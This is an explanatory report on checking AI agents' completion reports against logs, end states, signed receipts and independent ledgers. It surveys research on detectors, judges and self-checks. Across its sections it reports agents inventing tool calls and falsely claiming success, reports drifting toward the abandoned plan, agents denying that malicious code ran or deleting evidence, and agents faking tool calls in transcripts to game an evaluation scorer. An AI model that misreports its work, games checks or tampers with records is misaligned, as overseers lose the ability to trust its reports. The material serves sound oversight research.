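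| Fresh reading of the end state | Software that queries the mailbox or folder afterwards | Missing, partial or wrong results | Actions that change nothing, such as reading a contract; results that existed before the agent started |

The log and the end state complement each other best, since each can expose much of what the other leaves hidden.

### How little of the log reaches the report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of an agent's work its report mentions. They used SWE-chat, the collection of coding sessions that Yang and colleagues also sampled. Of its 5,851 sessions, 5,115 had a usable report and a log. A language model split each report into claims, and matching rules, backed by the same model, paired each claim with at most one logged action. Omission is the share of actions that no claim matches:

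omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim ÷ all actions in the log)

The average was 0.906, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven.

The omission rate is high mostly because the reports are short, which isn't a sign of trouble in itself. If each claim can match only one action, "I updated all 39 files" counts as reporting a single edit, and even a perfect report with the median four claims about 59 actions has an omission rate of 1 − 4/59, or 0.93. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher.

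In a second test, a model saw only the report and tried to reconstruct the log as a list of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Its lists had an average F1 score of 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and extra items. The claim that a reader can recover about a fifth of the log is based on this score, but the reader was a model and didn't have to name any particular file or command.

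Reports can also drift towards what the agent had planned to do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned each plan, log and report into a sequence of action types. Divergence is the share of the plan that the log doesn't contain in the planned order. They call the drift "repair" and define it as

repair = share of the report that fits the plan − share of the report that fits the log

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. The log shows it read the file, edited it, read it again and edited it again. Divergence is one third because one of the three planned steps, the test run, is missing from the log. If the agent reports, "I edited the file and ran the tests," both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

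Across 2,327 sessions, the median repair score was zero, but scores rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). When agents had abandoned most of their plan, their reports usually resembled the plan more than the log.

The formula produces part of this rise. If the log contains the whole plan in order, whatever fits the plan must also fit the log, so repair can't be above zero. The further the log departs from the plan, the higher the repair score can be. The researchers adjusted for sequence length, but that doesn't remove this effect.

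The measure is also too coarse to detect some false claims. It counts a text search run from the command line as the same type of action as a test run, so the claim "all tests pass" would be consistent with a log that contained only searches. The drift is a good reason to look for planned steps that the agent skipped but reported as done, but it can't show how many reports are false.

### From a claim to its evidence

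To check a report against the records, a person or a program can go through it claim by claim:

1. Split the report into statements that can be true or false separately. "I've emailed the invoice and saved a copy" contains two.
2. Look for a tool call that could have carried out each claimed action, and compare its arguments with the claim. If the log is complete and has no such call, the agent invented the action.
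3. Read the result of the call. An error, or a message that the service has only queued the request, doesn't support "sent".
4. Test the end state against a condition written beforehand.
5. Give a verdict, and allow for "unknown".

The condition in step 4 must be specific. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses the example of an agent that enters an invoice in a database. The action succeeds only if the row exists, the invoice number matches and the amount matches. A test for the row alone would pass a half-finished entry. Software can't work out these conditions from the tool call, so someone has to write them for each kind of task.

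For step 5, *AgentEval* (2026) uses three verdicts: the records establish success, a violation, or neither. Without the third verdict, a checker has to treat missing evidence as success or failure.

Even a short report can require a lot of checking. In an example from *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on saving for a house. The agent answers, "Done—report updated." The trace contains 51 events, and the checker has 30 criteria to apply. Some concern the end state, such as whether the stored savings goal is $20,000. Others require comparing the saved figures with the data the tools returned, or searching the trace for a particular step, such as consulting the user's bank account before giving a total.

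A record of an edit can support the claim "I edited the handler", but a claim about an outcome, such as "the bug is fixed", needs a check that the agent ran after the edit. About a third of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted were about outcomes. Yang and colleagues recommend that a report state only what the agent's actions establish. For example, the report on the plugin that later hung could have said that the agent had tested it only with a mock client.

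*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that graphs the links between an agent's claims and the record of its session, so that a reviewer can trace a claim back to a file, a command or a test. The software copies the session's record unchanged, then a model groups the entries and draws links such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". Because these links are the model's interpretation, a reviewer still has to open the entry behind a "supports" link to see the evidence itself. Kim and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a data-analysis session and a coding session, but did not measure how many false claims it exposes.

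A valid citation and a valid log can still be attached to the wrong claim, run or version of a source, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actions with Receipts*. Their receipts tie each claim to an exact passage, the version of the source that the agent saw and the steps that came before the claim.

### Five claims about one invoice

Suppose the user asks the agent to read Harlow's contract, email Dana the March invoice, save a copy, mark the invoice as sent in the billing sheet and set a payment reminder. The agent reports that it has done all five.

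| Claim | Execution log | End state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I read the contract" | A call that returned the contract's full text | Nothing to test | Supported by the log |
| "I emailed the March invoice to Dana" | A successful mail call with "Invoice-February.pdf" attached | A message to Dana with February's invoice | False: wrong object |
| "I saved a copy in the Harlow folder" | A copy call that returned "folder is read-only" | No March invoice in the folder | False: failed call |
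| "I marked it as sent in the billing sheet" | A successful update to the row for March | The row reads "sent" | Supported, but see below |
| "I set a reminder for April 30" | No calendar call | No reminder | False: invented call |

A checker that only looks for a matching call will catch the false claim about the reminder but miss the other two. If it also reads the results, it will catch the failed copy. To catch the false claim about February's invoice, it needs to read the arguments of the mail call or the message itself.

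Some logs record an action but not its arguments, such as an email's recipient. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reviews a draft internet standard on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. The standard's seven minimum fields for an audit log include the action requested but not its arguments. A log with only those fields would show that the agent sent an email, so the false claim about the March invoice would look true.

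An end state is independent evidence of an action only if the agent couldn't have produced it without taking that action. The billing sheet fails this test because the agent did update the row, as it claimed, but the row now lists the March invoice as sent when it wasn't. Anyone who later checks the sheet to confirm that the agent emailed the invoice will find that it matches the agent's report, because the agent wrote both.

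### What a signature proves

Developers often propose protecting logs with cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or message that changes if the content does. If the mail provider recorded the hash of each attachment, a program could tell that Dana's attachment wasn't the March invoice without opening either file. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so editing an old entry breaks the links after it. A signature requires a secret key, so a valid one shows that somebody with the key produced the entry and that nobody has changed it since.

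A log's hash chain can pass verification even if its entries were false when they were written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by altering aider, a coding tool, to keep a false record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The record's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Signatures are more useful when whoever makes the claim doesn't hold the signing key. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for every call. The model never sees the key, so it can't forge a receipt for an email it didn't send. *Assay* (2026), a tool for software projects, works on the same principle. Each uses a single key to create and check signatures, so the receipts prove nothing to someone who doesn't trust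 whoever holds that key.

A signature also protects only the fields it covers. Basu's receipt includes facts from the tool's output, such as a sender's name, and a count of results. The checker compares the agent's claims with both. According to the published formula, the signature covers the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output, but not the facts or the count. The paper nevertheless states that changing the count would invalidate the signature. A careful checker would have to recompute the facts and the count from the original output.

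Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented scenarios, 1,200 of them with a planted error. It caught 94.2% of fabricated tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing, and it raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six kinds of error were equally common, so the overall rate should be the average of the six published rates, about 87%.

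The test was also easier than everyday use in one respect, because each fabricated call came with an identifier that a program could look up and find didn't exist. A sentence such as "I've emailed the invoice" has no identifier, so the checker first has to work out which call it refers to. Basu's system asks the model to attach an identifier to each claim, but 8% to 15% of replies, depending on the model, didn't comply.

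According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs its models' reasoning, and Google signs both reasoning and requests to use tools. The signatures let the provider recognise its own model's text when a developer sends it back, but outsiders can't use them to prove where the text came from. A signed request to send an email also doesn't show that a mail service received the request.

### Receipts from the outside service

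A mail service can confirm that it received an email more reliably than the agent or its harness can. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a system in which the service that receives a call signs a receipt. The receipt includes the type of action, the time, hashes of the input and output, and whether the call succeeded, failed or was refused. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and adds it to a public log from which nobody can remove entries unnoticed. The owner can later look up the receipts, check their signatures and decrypt the contents.

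A receipt is only 467 bytes and takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create, not counting the time to send it to the public log. But services have no particular reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Users do have informal versions, such as a shop's order confirmation.

Receipts are good evidence that an action happened, but a missing one is less conclusive. If the owner finds no receipt for the email to Dana, the agent may never have called the service. But the service may not issue receipts, or the public log may have returned only some of the matching entries. Figuera's system can prove that each receipt is genuine, but it can't prove that the log returned all of them.

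Zhao illustrates this difference with a hypothetical teaching case about a firm whose agent sends email. The agent's log is signed and passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable" until another record shows who sent the fourth email.

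Auditors distinguish between occurrence, meaning that recorded events happened, and completeness, meaning that every event was recorded. A false report of a completed action is an error of occurrence, but proving it usually requires a complete record. For example, a mail gateway's log can show that an agent never sent an email only if the log has no gaps for the period in question and the agent had no other way to send mail. If part of the log is missing, the agent's claim is unsupported but not proven false.

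### Comparing the harness with a second record

Most of these checks assume that the harness's log is complete and has not been falsified. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Logs can also lose entries without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies went missing for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in the logs showed a gap.

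The researchers added a second record, called a ledger, outside the harness's control. It stores every message between the harness and the model, every process that starts and every file that changes. A program then compares the two records. Entries found only in the ledger were omitted from the harness's record, and entries found only in the harness's record were fabricated or rewritten.

In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations, and the search for fabrications raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test it found 109 of 115, but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers extended the list of exceptions.

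These figures measure how well the method catches false logs, not false work reports. If a model writes "I've emailed the invoice" without calling the mail tool, the sentence appears in both records, so they match. The ledger's process and file records are more useful in such cases. In 11 runs, the team had the harness change a failed test result into a pass before the model saw it, so the false result entered the model's messages too. The ledger exposed all 11 because it had separately stored the test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure.

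Agents may also tamper with the record. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation but attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tested ways of altering them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### What the end state can't settle

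Checking the end state avoids many of these problems. In two further sets of 56 trials in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, it cut false completions from nine in one set and 37 in the other to none in either. Across 144 matched pairs in *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), such checks reduced incorrect final claims by 0.28 on the paper's pooled scale (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.38). They made no difference with a GPT model that already reported more cautiously.

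However, timing can mislead a checker. Some systems display changes late, so a check that runs too early will reject a true claim. A check that runs only at the end can credit the agent with a result that already existed. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), which concerns robots, notes that a final image can't establish that an object moved. Likewise, a March invoice in the Harlow folder doesn't show that the agent saved it today unless the checker also knows what the folder contained this morning.

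Evidence can go out of date too. If an agent runs the tests, edits the code again and reports that all tests pass, the log contains a real test run, but of the earlier code. *Assay* marks claims as stale when the code they depend on changes.

Sometimes the agent removes the evidence. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents with a file that posed as a legitimate code library but could run unwanted code and leave a marker file behind. The code ran in 62 trials, but agents mentioned the security problem in only 13 of their final reports, and some of those falsely denied that the code had run. In some trials, the agent had deleted or overwritten the marker, so the final state of the folder gave no sign of what had happened, but a separate log of file changes still showed it.

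An agent can also read a page correctly and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In one test, a browser agent had to log in to a practice website. It typed the username and password, clicked "Login" and saw a "Logout" link. It correctly noted that the link meant the login had worked, but then clicked it and logged itself out. The page now showed a "Login" link, which the agent reported as a sign of a successful login.

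Every call in that log succeeded, and the link the agent cited was on the page. A checker that only matched the agent's claim to an observation would have passed it, and signed receipts would have confirmed each click. The test caught the error because the researcher had decided beforehand that success meant a "Logout" link on the final page, rather than letting the agent choose what counted as evidence.

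### Privacy, volume and logs that nobody reads

A log detailed enough to show whether an agent did what it reported contains a lot of private information. An email agent's log would include much of the mailbox. The privacy risk is greater if nobody can edit the log. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, a permanent log of what the agent read would have kept the password even if the agent had managed to delete the email.

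Some proposals partly address the privacy problem. *Towards ProofWeave* (2026) applies privacy checks before a record enters its permanent ledger, and Zhao recommends that a second record keep only the fields needed for a verdict. Figuera's receipts contain hashes instead of the messages, but the public log still shows which service signed each receipt, and an owner who loses the decryption key loses access to every past receipt.

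Storage is a smaller problem. The ledger Dai and colleagues tested needs at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checks, though their own version used 2.78 times as much. Figuera estimates that a computer could verify 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds.

People read much more slowly and are poor at spotting false records. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to look for alterations in agents' records, with three people reading each copy. By majority vote, the readers identified 37% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered ones. Sometimes nobody looks at a record for weeks, as happened with the log of Claude Haiku 4.5's submission to the Philadelphia police.

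Regulation will produce more logs, but they won't necessarily be useful. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. As Zhao points out, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would show whether a particular claim is true.

A reviewer can save time by starting from the report, which is usually much shorter than the log, and looking up each reported action in the log. But the reviewer would then have no reason to look for actions the report omits, such as submitting a form that nobody had asked for.

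## Can automatic checkers catch what users miss?

Software can compare every claim in a work report with the log, which few users have time to do. Some checkers apply fixed rules, such as requiring the log to contain a successful mail call if the report mentions an email. Others use a language model to judge whether the report is true, with or without access to the log.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* describes a checker that, where it can, uses fixed rules to test whether the log contains a particular tool call, whether events happened in the right order, and whether a file exists. The checker looks only at the log entries cited for a claim to confirm that the agent made a call, but searches the whole log to confirm that it did not. A language model assesses claims that need interpretation.

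*AgentLTL* (2026) describes another rule, which requires every entity in the agent's final answer to appear in an earlier tool result. This would catch an invented booking reference. But if the agent looked up the invoice and Dana's address and never called the mail tool, "I've emailed the March invoice to Dana" would pass, because the invoice and Dana both appear in earlier tool results.

Confident wording doesn't affect a checker that applies fixed rules, but such checkers handle ordinary prose poorly. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked the claims in coding agents' reports against logs, rules produced only 45.2% of the verdicts, and a language model produced nearly all the rest.

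### Judging a whole conversation

In June 2026, Advani published a test of five models as judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Advani gave them customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, including about 95 in which the agent had falsely claimed success and 105 in which it had succeeded. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level. Advani tried five prompts, including one that removed the agent's closing message and one that supplied a checklist.

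The study reports the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect judge would get 1.

The best judge score was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on conversations without the closing message. GPT-4o scored 0.488 on the full conversations, slightly worse than guessing. Giving the judges the official task specification, with a list of the expected actions, didn't help.

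Advani concludes that the judges mistook confident wording for evidence. On a scale from zero to one, three of them rated conversations that ended in an admission of failure 0.27 to 0.36 more suspicious than conversations that ended in a claim of success. A message like "Your refund has been processed" therefore reassured a judge whether or not the refund existed. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because the best judge still reached only 0.605 when Advani removed everything the agent had written and left only the user's requests and the tool calls and results.

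A much simpler program did better. It counts words and two-word phrases in a conversation and has learned from labelled examples which ones tend to accompany false success. On tasks that were not in the training data, two versions scored 0.83 and 0.85, while a fine-tuned neural network with 184 million parameters scored 0.83. The version based on decision trees takes about a millisecond per conversation, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

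The program learns what false successes tend to look like in one setting, without checking whether a refund exists. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, the simpler of the two versions recovered to about 0.8. A company with thousands of similar conversations could collect those examples, but someone who uses an agent for their own email could not.

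If the detector flags 10% of conversations, it finds 72% of the false successes, and half of its alarms are wrong. Advani reports that the best judge found only 13% at the same flag rate, but this comparison is misleading. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the conversations in the detector's test and nearly half in the judge's. With so many false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of conversations can find only about a fifth of them. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so the detector's 0.83 against the judge's 0.64 is the fairer comparison.

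The results from AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated personal apps, are even less useful for this question. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.54 and the best detector 0.95 at separating failures that the agent had reported as successes from failures it had admitted. But the judges assessed whether the agent had completed its task, which it never had, so a perfect judge would have given every run the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. Users don't need the detector, since the agent's own status already shows which failures it admitted.

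### Checking each claim against the log

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published FaithDetector, which uses a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It receives the work report and the record of the session up to that point, compares each claim in the report with the record, and gives a verdict with supporting evidence. Its instructions draw on patterns the researchers had found in earlier false reports, such as a test result that belonged to an older version of the code.

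For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports:

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 2.2% | 4.2% |

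In one report, an agent claimed that a list had "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector flagged the claim, but the plain request did not. In another, an agent said that installing some packages had created a lock file, which records their exact versions. The researchers accepted this claim because the file had not existed before and a successful installation normally creates it. FaithDetector wrongly flagged it because nobody had looked at the file afterwards.

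The list of patterns may not fully explain the improvement, because FaithDetector also had to judge each claim individually, while the plain request let the model stop after finding a few problems. The researchers also excluded claims that the records could neither confirm nor refute, which a checker in everyday use would have to handle.

FaithDetector's results are compatible with Advani's because the two studies tested for different errors. Suppose an agent gives a refund to a customer who isn't entitled to one and reports, "Your refund has been processed." Yang's team would call the report faithful because the log shows the refund. The benchmark would count the task as failed because the refund shouldn't be in the database, so Advani would count the report as a false success. To catch that error, a judge has to work out what should have happened, while FaithDetector only has to compare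 the report with the log.

The studies also used different generations of models and reported different measures, but their results can be roughly compared using AUROC. For a checker that gives only yes or no verdicts, AUROC is the average of the share of false claims it flags and the share of true claims it doesn't flag. FaithDetector scores 0.92 on this measure, and the plain request scores 0.78. Even the plain request did better than Advani's best judge, so the special instructions can't explain the whole gap. The rest could come from the newer model, the easier question or the kind of work, but neither study varied these separately.

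A model judge can also do well with simple cases if it sees the tool calls. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the judge generally detected when an agent claimed success without completing the task. When one agent wrote in an email that a handbook was attached, the judge flagged that the tool call contained no attachment.

Access to the log doesn't guarantee a good verdict, though. In the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the model that handled the claims the rules couldn't place was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. They checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, without seeing them beforehand:

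| Human verdict | Model accepted the claim | Model rejected the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the log (36) | 29 | 7 |
| Not supported (63) | 37 | 26 |

The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder found unsupported. Its agreement with the coder (Cohen's kappa) was 0.185, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. When it rejected a claim it was usually right (26 of 33), but more than half of the claims it accepted were unsupported (37 of 66). These were the harder claims, and the researchers had balanced the sample across the model's verdicts, so these rates don't apply to reports in general. Still, they show that a checker can be right about most of the claims it rejects and miss most of the unsupported ones.

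### What a user would see over 1,000 claims

The number of alarms a user sees depends on how many claims are false to begin with. If a share f of N claims is false, and the checker flags a share r of the false claims and a share a of the true ones, then

true alarms = N × f × r

false alarms = N × (1 − f) × a

misses = N × f × (1 − r)

The table uses FaithDetector's rates, 87.0% for r and 2.2% for a. About a fifth of the claims in FaithDetector's test were false, close to the share in the first row. The percentages come from the unrounded numbers.

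| False claims among 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Alarms that are correct | Unflagged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 174 | 18 | 26 | 91% | 3.2% |
| 50 | 43 | 21 | 7 | 67% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 9 | 22 | 1 | 28% | 0.1% |

The reports in the test contained just under six claims each, so 1,000 claims would come from about 174 reports. In the first row, the user would see 192 alarms, or slightly more than one per report. By checking only those, the user would find 174 of the 200 false claims. With the plain request, the user would find 119, miss 81 and see 33 false alarms.

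If agents become more honest, the number of false alarms barely changes, but true alarms become rare. In the last row, nearly three in four alarms are false. The calculation assumes that the checker's error rates stay the same, but the few remaining false claims might well be harder to catch.

### How people respond to alarms and silence

According to older research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), false alarms often lead people to stop using an automatic aid, while the absence of an alarm can lead to errors of omission. A user who gets the alarms in the last row, which are mostly false, might start to dismiss them. With the better alarms in the first row, the greater danger is that the user takes the absence of an alarm as approval.

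*Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) measured how an AI checker's misses affected people looking for visual defects in a game. When the AI had missed a defect, participants who used it judged the image correctly in 24.6% of cases, compared with 34.8% for those working alone. Participants who also received detailed background information did as well as those without the AI (35.7%), so they seem to have relied more on their own judgment. The study suggests that false alarms misled testers too, but the evidence is weaker because even people working alone had low accuracy on those images.

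An agent's user could react in the same way. Suppose someone normally catches 40% of false claims. With a checker, they look only at the claims it flags and judge all of those correctly. They would catch 87% with FaithDetector. With a judge that flags 41% of unsupported claims, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in the hand check, they would catch 41%, about the same as without a checker. They might also feel safer, although nobody has tested that.

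A designer can make a checker more sensitive and accept more false alarms. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports that security analysts who work with language models worry less about false alarms than about attacks missed because someone trusted the model too much. One analyst suggested tuning the models towards false alarms, because a missed attack does far more harm than a false alarm, which an analyst can dismiss. The same setting makes sense when an agent says it has backed up a database and the next step is a deletion, but it would mostly waste the user's time when the agent says it has tidied a downloads folder.

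People who review a checker's output don't reliably catch its mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives, and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They rarely revised their own ratings, even when they had recognised a problem with the judge's.

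### Trials of people with a checker

No published trial appears to have compared how users with and without a checker handle planted false completion reports. The closest work is *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that carries out scientific research and keeps a detailed record of it. Separate audit agents can trace a claim through the record, answer a scientist's questions about it and rerun an analysis.

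The researchers inserted errors into the system's research claims. An audit agent working alone found them with an F1 score of 96.5%. People with access to an audit agent reported findings that matched the inserted errors at nine times the rate of people who had only the paper and the code.

This result is encouraging, and checking a research claim against a record is similar to checking a work report. But a ratio doesn't show how many errors people still missed. The audit agent also gave its users access to the full research record, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the checker from the benefit of a better log.

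In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested what a checker should show people. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web and judged sentences written by Google's Gemini models. It was correct on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while unassisted online raters averaged 75.1%.

Raters relied too much on the checker when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, they did better where the checker was right and no worse where it was wrong. The best arrangement raised overall accuracy to 91.3% by using the checker's verdict when it was confident and giving raters the 280 least certain sentences, along with the evidence. However, as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of assistance that steered them toward an answer became harmful.

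*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) also found that people relied more on AI answers when they were given an AI explanation, and links this to poorer detection of errors. These results suggest that when an agent reports completed work, showing the user the relevant log entry or the Sent folder is better than showing only the word "verified".

### Asking the agent to check itself

The easiest checker to use is the agent itself, since a user can just ask, "Did you really send it?" But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such a check often relies on the same information as the work it is checking. An agent whose notes wrongly list the March invoice as attached may consult the same notes when the user asks. The paper cites an experiment with deliberately faulty tools in which agents flagged explicit errors in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%.

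Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured this with ten agents on command-line tasks. They found the point where each agent first had a complete solution, replayed its actions in a fresh environment to see whether the solution was correct, and compared the result with the agent's own check.

The agents checked their work in 99.5% of cases but found only 61.4% of the wrong solutions. Solutions that failed a check were wrong 92.7% of the time, but those that passed were right only 51.5% of the time. The agents repaired only about half of the errors they had correctly detected.

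The 51.5% is low partly because the tasks were hard. The published rates imply that about two thirds of the first solutions were wrong. If 90% had been right, a clean self-check would have been correct about 95% of the time at the same detection rates. A clean self-check is therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where the user most needs it.

Models are also more lenient towards work that appears as their own earlier in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code either in a new conversation or after writing it. The AUROC for telling working code from broken code was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in a follow-up turn and 0.89 when the model rated the code in the same response that produced it. Merely telling a model that it had written the code did not cause the bias. A user who wants a model's opinion should therefore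 start a new conversation and supply the log.

A separate checker also seems to be better value than having agents recheck their own work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to coding agents. A second model that started with a fresh context and could run its own tests raised the share of solved tasks by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 3.9 to 6.6 on another, and added at most 25% to the cost. When agents had to recheck their own work before finishing, the change ranged from a slight loss to a gain of about six points. The versions that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish added 48% to 76% to the cost.

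In three of four comparisons, the second model helped more when it worked from the task alone than when it also used the agent's claims as a guide. The differences were small, but they fit the idea that an agent's account can mislead a checker. The study measured task success rather than the honesty of reports, so it is only indirect evidence about false completion claims.

Reviewing a plan doesn't ensure an honest report either. In *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026), a model reviewed its own plan and correctly listed everything it had to do, but then accepted its own unsupported claim that the work was complete.

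Asking an agent to recheck its work can create a new problem. In one run from the comparison of 17 designs, an agent asked to recheck a deployment pushed test content to the served branches, left it there and failed the task. Similarly, an agent asked whether it sent an invoice might send it again to make sure. It is safer to ask for a link to the sent message and tell the agent not to send anything.
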